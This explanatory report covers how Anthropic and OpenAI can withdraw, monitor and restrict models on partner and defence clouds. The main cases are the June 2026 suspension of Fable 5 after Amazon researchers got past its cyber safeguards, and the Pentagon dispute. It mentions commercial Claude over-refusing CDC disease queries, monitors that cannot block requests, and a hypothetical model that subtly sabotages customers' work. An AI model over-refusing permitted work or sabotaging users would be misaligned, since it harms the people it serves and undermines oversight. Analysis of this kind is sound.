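Outsiders can't tell how many people at Amazon or Google have authorised access to Claude's weights, whether the weights stay encrypted while a host's machines are using them, or what Anthropic's contracts allow it to inspect. Habryka was surprised to learn that anyone at either company might have authorised access.

Version 2.2 called for plans for independent security testing and audits, but the findings were to go to Anthropic's management. The February report omits one appendix and part of the passage on two-person approval, both for public safety. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't asked for an outside review of the August report. Even a theft of the weights might stay secret, since California's reporting duty usually wouldn't cover it.

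Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. But Anthropic could explain the scope of its promise without describing any controls. Habryka suggested three ways to do so, in order of preference: writing an explicit exception for major cloud providers, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it. Anthropic did none of these in the February report or in version 3.4.

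## Whether a developer can withdraw a model from partner clouds

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models everywhere, including from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, to comply with a government order. It had released them three days earlier. AWS announced the cut-off about four hours after the order arrived, so a host can remove a model quickly. It is much less clear whether a host would do so just because a developer had decided that a popular model was too dangerous to sell.

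### What the policies promise

Version 1.0 of the RSP set out what Anthropic would do if a model already on sale proved more dangerous than its tests had suggested. Anthropic would stop supplying the model to new customers and check whether any existing use amounted to a safety emergency. If one did, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving those customers. Anthropic didn't expect to have to withdraw models in most cases, because it had designed its tests to give a warning slightly below the level of ability that concerned it. It also promised that if it paused training, its partners would keep access to the models they already had.

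Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the company's firmest promise to withdraw a model. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't put them in place immediately, it would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or sending requests in a particular field to a weaker model. If those weren't enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready, or delete the model's weights if the problem was their security. Anthropic thought it would rarely need these stronger steps.

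On Bedrock, Anthropic could not withdraw the model or delete all copies of its weights by itself. AWS would have to stop serving the model and delete its copy of the weights.

Version 3.4 has no clause on taking a released model out of service. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research: when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, and when all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures. In other cases, it promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". Pausing deployment could mean withdrawing a model already on sale, but it more naturally means holding back a new one.

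None of this clearly applied to the flaw that led to the June order, which concerned cyberattacks. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, but set no danger threshold and required no safeguards for them. Version 3.4 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not for cyberattacks.

OpenAI and Google promise less than Anthropic did in version 2.2. Their frameworks cover responding to incidents, but not withdrawing a released model from a host.

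### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was at first available on Bedrock in two AWS regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, according to AWS's launch post (Channy, 2026). It also went on sale through Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

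AWS told Bedrock customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Two outage-tracking pages, Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) and IsDown's *Outage in Amazon AI* (2026), logged the message at 01:26 UTC on 13 June. That was four hours and five minutes after Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern (21:21 UTC).

That interval ends when AWS told its customers, but AWS had probably removed the models by then. Pingoru recorded the notice's status as "monitoring", a label that companies normally use once they have acted. Anthropic also needed part of the four hours to read the letter and decide what to do, so AWS itself may have needed only a short time.

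There is less evidence for the other two clouds. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 in all versions of its Copilot coding assistant on 12 June (GitHub 2026). Copilot is a separate product from Foundry, but Anthropic itself runs Claude in Foundry and could have stopped the service there without waiting for Microsoft.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June but have no entry for its suspension or return in the next four weeks. The omission is a little surprising, because Google used the same page on 25 June to announce a clerical correction to a service agreement. The best evidence that Google complied is that Anthropic said it was removing access for all users and later promised to "re-enable" access on Google Cloud.

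### How Fable 5 came back

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, in a letter to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that Fable 5 would return to the company's own platforms on 1 July and to the three clouds "as quickly as possible".

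Fable 5 returned to Bedrock with little delay. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, got an answer from the model there at 3:50 pm Japan time on 1 July, or 2:50 am Eastern. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model listed in five AWS regions, up from two in June, but no longer in Stockholm. Requests through a global route returned errors, and the interface for AWS's newer Mantle engine reported that the model did not exist. Classmethod hadn't tested the Mantle interface in June, so at least that fault may have been unrelated to the suspension.

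*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that customers of all three clouds regained access soon after 1 July, but gives no dates. The article discloses a link to Amazon's board. Amazon has confirmed in an undated post that Fable 5 returned to Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS.

| Platform | Cut off | Back in service |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and API | 12 June | 1 July |
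| Amazon Bedrock | 12 June, with a notice at 9:26 pm Eastern | By 2:50 am Eastern on 1 July |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Probably 12 June, since Anthropic runs it | Confirmed, but undated |
| Google Cloud | Probably 12 June, but no dated notice | Soon after 1 July |
| Microsoft Foundry | Probably 12 June, when GitHub Copilot lost the model | Soon after 1 July |

Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for about 19 days, after only three days on sale.

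Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Classmethod listed the classifier among the changes on Bedrock, but relied on Anthropic's announcement and didn't test it. If the classifier was running on Bedrock on 1 July, AWS installed a new safeguard about as quickly as Anthropic did.

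The quick return also suggests that AWS kept its copy of the weights, or could easily get another. Cutting off access satisfied an order about who could use the model, but it wouldn't have been enough in the cases where version 2.2 of the RSP called for deleting the weights.

### Amazon's part in the suspension

Amazon, which hosts Fable 5 and is a major investor in Anthropic, made the report that led to the suspension. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to media reports summarised by Nolan (2026) in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*. Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether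 Amazon ran the tests for that reason.

Amazon would not confirm the tests at the time, and said only that governments often consult it about security risks. Anthropic later identified Amazon's researchers as the source. It said their method got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the report, thought officials had misread it. She said the researchers had used publicly known flaws and code they had planted flaws in, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). In her view, defenders need to use AI this way.

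Anthropic's own tests support her. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It said that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre also thought Fable's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", before and after the fix. The government may have had other reasons to act. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the bypass, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned this to the company.

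Amazon deserves credit as a host for testing another company's model, which its safety framework didn't require. But AWS seems to have kept selling Fable 5 until Anthropic asked it to stop, since AWS gave that request as the reason in its notice. If Jassy thought the flaw was serious enough to raise with senior officials, AWS could itself have suspended the model on Bedrock. Perhaps Amazon thought the flaw deserved attention but not a withdrawal. It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw before Jassy spoke to the government.

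Amazon had conflicting financial interests. It lost sales of Fable 5 on Bedrock, and the order came at a bad time for it as an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a public listing that month after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. But Amazon is also investing in OpenAI and trains its own Nova models. There is no evidence that rivalry played a part in the report.

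### The request that Anthropic refused

Anthropic may have had a chance to withdraw Fable 5 without an order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them.

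A source familiar with Anthropic gave Nolan a different account, saying the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not been told earlier of a threat to national security. It is unclear when the 90 minutes began. If they started when the letter arrived at 5:21 pm, AWS's notice came more than two and a half hours after the deadline.

Both accounts fit with Anthropic having declined to act before the order came. It argued publicly that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind, and that releases would essentially stop across the industry if one such weakness justified "recalling a commercial model". Judging by the test results it published later, this position was reasonable, and nothing in the RSP clearly required it to do more. But the refusal shows that a voluntary withdrawal depends first on the developer and only then on any host. Anthropic had to judge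 a flaw in its newest product within hours, while preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to make such judgements more consistent, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to use;
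- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's method would probably score low on the first, since weaker models could do the same work. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations", but it doesn't commit to withdrawing the model. The draft could still be useful for partner clouds, because all three hosts are helping to write it and could agree on how quickly each must install a fix.

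### Why June was an easy case for the hosts

AWS had a legal reason to comply, in addition to Anthropic's request, because it knew about the order and might have broken the law itself by continuing to serve foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It did not assume that every intermediary had complied, and advised companies to check whether any provider was routing requests to the suspended models.

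AWS went further than the government's order, which barred only foreign nationals. It cut off Americans too, because Anthropic asked it to. This is the episode's best evidence of a host following a developer's wishes, but it is weak because AWS would have struggled in any case to check the nationality of everyone who used its customers' software.

Fable 5 was also very new. Most companies can't have rebuilt much of their software around it in three days, and AWS told them they could keep using Opus 4.8 "in full confidence". Even so, Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before it went offline.

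Removing a model after a year of use would cause far more disruption. A hospital might have tested its software only with that model, and its regulator might expect it to repeat the tests with any replacement. Greenberg Traurig warned that even a switch to Opus 4.8 might require a company to review its data restrictions, its promises to customers and the rules of its industry. If no government had ordered the removal, the host would have to explain to all these customers why it had acted on the developer's word.

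### Notice periods and reserved capacity

Cloud customers usually get weeks or months of warning before a model is withdrawn. On 28 May, for instance, Google Cloud gave users of two preview versions of its image models 50 days, until 17 July, to switch. A developer that had found a dangerous flaw would need to withdraw the model sooner.

Anthropic's published terms for Bedrock are poorly suited to withdrawing a model because of a safety flaw. Anthropic can suspend customers who break the rules, but customers affected by a safety flaw haven't broken any. It can also end a contract without giving a reason, but the required 30 days' notice is too long. Anthropic might well withdraw the model anyway, and the consequences would probably be modest because the terms limit damages.

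Foundry customers may have a stronger claim. According to the trade publication Virtualization Review (2026), Anthropic is responsible for the service-level agreement for its models there, the promise of how reliably they will run. A voluntary withdrawal might break that promise, whereas a provider can usually cite a government order to excuse downtime.

Large customers can reserve capacity by committing in advance to a fixed amount of computing for a model, which Google calls Provisioned Throughput. A reservation doesn't guarantee that the model stays available. When Google retired Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June, reserved capacity ended along with ordinary access. But Gemini is Google's own model. If Anthropic abruptly withdrew Claude from Google Cloud, Google might have to refund customers with reservations or move them to another model, so it would want its agreement with Anthropic to settle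 who pays.

The agreements between developers and hosts may already cover emergency withdrawals. They could let Anthropic demand removal within an hour, or require it to give months of notice unless the law requires otherwise. The June case is consistent with either, since a legal order would probably have overridden a notice period.

### Who loses money

The developer usually loses more from a withdrawal than the host does. According to AWS, it sells Fable 5 through its online marketplace, and the charges appear on customers' bills under the developer's name. If Anthropic withdrew Claude from Bedrock, some customers would switch to a GPT model there, so Anthropic would lose their business while AWS kept it.

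Fable 5 is also an expensive product. It launched in Foundry at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (Microsoft). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Moving customers to an older Claude model would reduce the lost revenue and make a withdrawal easier for Anthropic to accept. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) provided for this kind of replacement.

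A host that has invested in the developer has more at stake. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. If a withdrawal lowered the developer's value, the host would lose money as a shareholder even if its cloud customers stayed, so it has a reason to argue for a quick fix instead of a withdrawal. But a shareholder would also suffer badly if someone used the model in a major attack, especially if the developer had asked for its removal and the host had delayed.

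Microsoft's position is different again, because its own licence to OpenAI's models means OpenAI may be unable to force a withdrawal from Azure.

A withdrawal also has to happen on every cloud at about the same time. If Anthropic removed a model from its own platform but Google needed another week, anyone trying to exploit the flaw that prompted the withdrawal would have a reason to move to Google Cloud. So would customers who still wanted the model, and Google could gain business from the delay.

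The June suspension may have made developers and hosts more reluctant to withdraw models. European politicians responded by calling for AI that foreign governments and companies couldn't switch off. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and the internet, and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. If a developer withdrew a model voluntarily, foreign customers would have the same worry about the developer as they have about the US government.

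### Withdrawals without an order

There appears to be no public case of a developer voluntarily removing a frontier model from another company's cloud for safety reasons. The nearest equivalents are routine retirements. Later in 2026, for example, Google Cloud announced that requests to xAI's Grok 4.1 would start to fail and advised customers to move to newer xAI models. A host can therefore routinely switch off a partner's model when it has warned customers and has a better version to offer.

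The lack of a safety case doesn't mean that hosts would refuse. Developers generally prefer to fix a flaw while the model stays on sale, which is often sensible. Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's method in about two weeks and might have been able to do so without taking Fable 5 offline. Withdrawal matters most for a flaw that no classifier can reliably catch, such as a tendency to sabotage customers' work in ways that look like ordinary mistakes.

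A developer could test how a host would respond before such a flaw appeared. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to run emergency exercises, including ones that required it to restrict access to a model. The governance commitments in version 3.4 don't include these exercises. Anthropic could still run one with AWS, Google and Microsoft, using an old model with few customers, and publish how long each company took to remove the model without being ordered to.

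## Usage restrictions in defense and intelligence clouds

Developers have the least control over their models in the clouds where governments do military and intelligence work. Anthropic barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or switch the model off. When Anthropic refused to drop these restrictions in February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says its own safeguards will enforce similar limits.

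### Government and classified regions

Cloud companies serve American agencies through separate regions, which are groups of data centres with tighter rules about who may run and use them. AWS GovCloud, for example, handles sensitive but unclassified work and is also open to private companies in regulated industries. Secret and top-secret work goes to other regions, which are not connected to the public internet and are run only by people with security clearances.

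Even on ordinary Bedrock, AWS keeps Anthropic's staff away from the machines and from customers' prompts. In classified work, a developer's safety staff would also need clearances to read a suspicious request, and might not understand it without knowing about the operation behind it. Somebody has to approve an updated classifier and carry it into the closed network before the host can use it. Agencies often get a model inside a contractor's software, in which case the developer's agreement is with the contractor.

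The public sees even less, and The Intercept had to sue for the records of military dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Laws on safety frameworks also do little to help, because the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) notes, and California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with certain federal contracts.

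### OpenAI's models on Azure

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned military use of its models. Wired reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had experimented with them in 2023 through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Some OpenAI employees weren't sure at the time whether the ban applied to Microsoft's customers. Both companies told Wired that OpenAI's policies had never applied to the Azure service, where customers accept Microsoft's terms.

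On that account, the Pentagon broke no rule, but OpenAI's ban did not stop the military from using the company's models.

OpenAI replaced its general ban on military use with narrower bans on developing weapons and harming people. In October 2024 The Intercept reported that US Africa Command had bought access to OpenAI's models through Azure. The purchase no longer conflicted with a general ban, and the uses OpenAI still banned were prohibited on Azure only if Microsoft had similar rules of its own.

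A similar question arose over Israel's military. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the October 2023 Hamas attack. OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with Israel's military. That may well be true, since an Azure customer needs no agreement with OpenAI, but it leaves open what the military did with OpenAI's models.

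Microsoft said in May 2025 that its acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct applied to Israel's defense ministry, and that it had found no evidence that the ministry had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also said that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. The Guardian later reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. In September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, saying that it had relied on its own business records and hadn't read the customer's content.

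Microsoft's action shows that a host can enforce usage rules against a military customer, even without reading its prompts. But Microsoft acted under its own rules, after a newspaper had done much of the investigating, and OpenAI appears to have had no part in the decision.

### Claude Gov and its safeguards

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, according to the March 2026 court decision reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Palantir ran Claude on AWS. The military has used Claude mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyze intelligence and find targets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

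In March 2025 the Pentagon also began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers and supplies through partners' platforms. The fullest public account of these models is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), where Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the government and Anthropic mostly didn't dispute.

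The experience of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 suggests why agencies want a separate model. The agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts, presumably because questions about disease can resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with its third-party partners and the government to fix the problem.

Claude Gov's real-time safeguards are much weaker than those on commercial Claude. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

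Anthropic's only role in deployment is to give the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model and decide whether to approve it. Once a Claude Gov model is running, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it, and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

Anthropic therefore has even less power to withdraw a model from these clouds than from Bedrock, where AWS cut off two models at Anthropic's request in June. If Anthropic found a dangerous flaw in a Claude Gov model, it would have to persuade the Pentagon or a contractor to stop using the model, or supply a new one and wait for them to test it.

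The RSP's Risk Reports may not have to cover Claude Gov either, since a model reserved for national security customers isn't "publicly deployed" in the ordinary sense.

### What governments may do that other customers may not

By January 2026 the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's first exceptions for government agencies, announced in June 2024, were narrower. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis but left in place the bans on malicious cyber operations and on designing or using weapons.

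The exception for cyber operations is large, since Anthropic built classifiers for Fable 5 partly to stop other customers from getting help with cyberattacks. A military, unlike a private company, has lawful reasons to attack an enemy's networks. But Anthropic can't check the agency's targets, so it has to trust that they are lawful.

The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout. Judge Lin described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. The ban on autonomous warfare is also narrower than the general ban on weapons development in Anthropic's commercial policy. It wouldn't prohibit an officer from using Claude to help plan a strike that a person then approved.

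For more than a year, the Pentagon didn't treat these restrictions as a security problem. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

### Fable 5.1 in GovCloud

Anthropic's leading commercial models are subject to more monitoring, even in a government region. When Fable 5.1 went on sale in GovCloud on 1 September 2026, AWS told customers there that the Covered Model rules applied.

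AWS announced no exception or separate terms for GovCloud, so storage and review presumably work as they do on ordinary Bedrock. AWS also mentioned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards but gave no date for their availability in GovCloud.

An agency may still have to wait for security approval before using the model. In May 2026, AWS's list of federal security authorisations, *Amazon Bedrock models*, included nine Claude models, none newer than the Claude 4.5 generation.

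The GovCloud announcement isn't evidence about secret or top-secret regions. Judging by their names, none of the six models Anthropic has designated as Covered Models is a Claude Gov model. A bank using Fable 5.1 may therefore face closer safety monitoring than an intelligence agency using Claude Gov.

### The Pentagon's demand

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and to make Claude available to the Pentagon and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

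Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the limit on lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude couldn't yet carry it out reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He supported the limit on surveillance because, he argued, AI made practices possible that existing law was never written to address. Anthropic also worried that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the limits.

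On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry, requiring every contract through which the Pentagon bought AI services to allow "any lawful use". Read literally, this requirement covers the Pentagon's contracts with AWS, Google and Microsoft, so those hosts could not pass on a developer's stricter rules either.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude is a danger to national security, while compelling its supply implies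 that it is essential.

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later, and the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 4 March.

In its security case, the government at first assumed that Anthropic had far more control over Claude than it did. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could try to disable or alter the model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". After Anthropic showed in court that it could not do this, the government's lawyers turned to the risk of the company supplying a sabotaged model in a future update.

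That risk is plausible. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model, but tests might miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. This is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had invoked two supply chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. They reached opposite results.

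| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law on supply chain risk | A provision for defense purchases, dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the sanctions on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
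| Was there a security risk? | No; Anthropic had no access to deployed models | Yes; the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No; the Pentagon acted over a contract term |

The judges saw the same restrictions differently. Judge Lin treated the refusals at the disease agency as a minor problem that Anthropic had quickly fixed. But the appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

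The appeals court and Judge Lin also gave different accounts of a disagreement over an overseas military operation. The appeals court referred to a dispute about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in the operation. According to Judge Lin, an Anthropic executive made a comment to a software supplier that supports the Pentagon's operations, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. On either account, Anthropic seems to have been discussing the operation with a contractor, since it had no records of its own to consult.

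Judge Lin relied partly on the government's own conduct. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, Michael emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials who really thought that Anthropic might sabotage its software would be unlikely to start using more of it.

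The appeals court's decision keeps the designation under the 2018 law in force, regardless of Judge Lin's ruling on the older one. Michael had insisted on 3 September, before that decision, that Anthropic was still designated for the Pentagon and the defense industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The administration wasn't united, however. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) contrasts Michael's position with remarks by the commerce secretary.

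By then the Pentagon had mostly stopped depending on Claude. According to Constantin, Michael confirmed in September that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon expected to move the rest by October. Officials also described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use.

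On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision left American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

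As of December 2026, the Pentagon still excludes Claude from its information systems. Judge Lin rejected the wider ban on federal use, but any agency can lawfully choose another supplier.

### What the ban meant for the clouds that sell Claude

Hegseth's announcement in February threatened Claude's cloud hosts as well as Anthropic. He said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, so on a literal reading each would have had to choose between that work and selling Claude to any customer.

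TechCrunch reported in March that all three hosts would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon, so they either didn't read the order as a ban on all dealings or didn't expect it to last. Judge Lin later called the order a "secondary boycott" and found that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. The government had stopped defending it by then; its lawyer said at a hearing on 30 July that the ban on all dealings was "no longer in case", according to Lawfare, a legal publication.

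The narrower exclusion still affects hosts because it covers the Pentagon's contractors as well as the Pentagon. A host can sell Claude to a bank, but it cannot include Claude in systems it supplies to the military.

The two may be hard to keep apart. Trade associations for government contractors told Judge Lin that some members had already built work done with Claude into their products and had no clear guidance on what to do. The effects also spread beyond defense, with one Anthropic partner switching to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers.

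Hosts therefore have a commercial reason to care about a developer's usage policy. If the Pentagon rejects one of the developer's rules, the host may have to stop offering the model to all its military customers, including those who never wanted to do what the rule forbids.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified use

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Pentagon, lists three red lines: OpenAI's technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

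OpenAI says it can enforce these limits better than Anthropic could. It supplies the models only through the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over their safeguards, and runs and updates its own classifiers. Security-cleared engineers and safety researchers will also be involved. OpenAI claims this will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the red lines.

| | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | OpenAI's models under the 2026 agreement |
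|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Those allowed by a usage policy with exceptions for government | "All lawful purposes", with some limits |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Not where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Real-time safeguards | A monitor that scores prompts but can't block them | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
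| What the developer can see | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Enough to verify the red lines, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI criticised other developers for weakening their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. Judge Lin's findings about Claude Gov largely support that criticism. If OpenAI's system works as described, it is a much better way to detect misuse.

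But OpenAI's evidence is its own description of what the system "will enable", which it published the day after the deal. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the safety layer that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on "safety theater".

The contract is also weaker than the red lines. It bars the Pentagon from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if the government later relaxes them. The wording OpenAI published cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, which supports this, but it includes no general statement that later changes don't count.

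OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry the model on board, which a cloud-only agreement doesn't allow. This is a good reason to expect that a drone won't run GPT in flight. It is a less convincing reason to expect that a model in a data centre won't choose the drone's targets before takeoff.

On 2 March the two sides strengthened the wording on surveillance. The models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including tracking people with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, wouldn't use the models without a new agreement.

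Suppose a Pentagon analyst uses an AI model to trace the movements of ten thousand Americans from a broker's location data. If the model is Claude Gov, it may refuse. If it complies, the monitor may record a high risk score, but nobody at Anthropic will see it. If the analyst uses an OpenAI model, the tracking would clearly break OpenAI's agreement, a classifier might flag it, and a cleared OpenAI employee might find out.

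The result is less clear if the analyst is looking for one foreign agent and also collects other people's movements in the process. The Pentagon could say it hadn't intentionally surveilled Americans. This is close to the case that worried Anthropic, in which the model gathers more than its user intended.

The agreement could also produce a conflict that the published terms don't settle. The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI controls the classifiers, which might block a lawful request. The Pentagon could then say that OpenAI is exercising the kind of veto that Hegseth rejected, and OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon accepted its discretion over safeguards. OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach by the government is to end the contract, which would be a drastic response to one blocked request.

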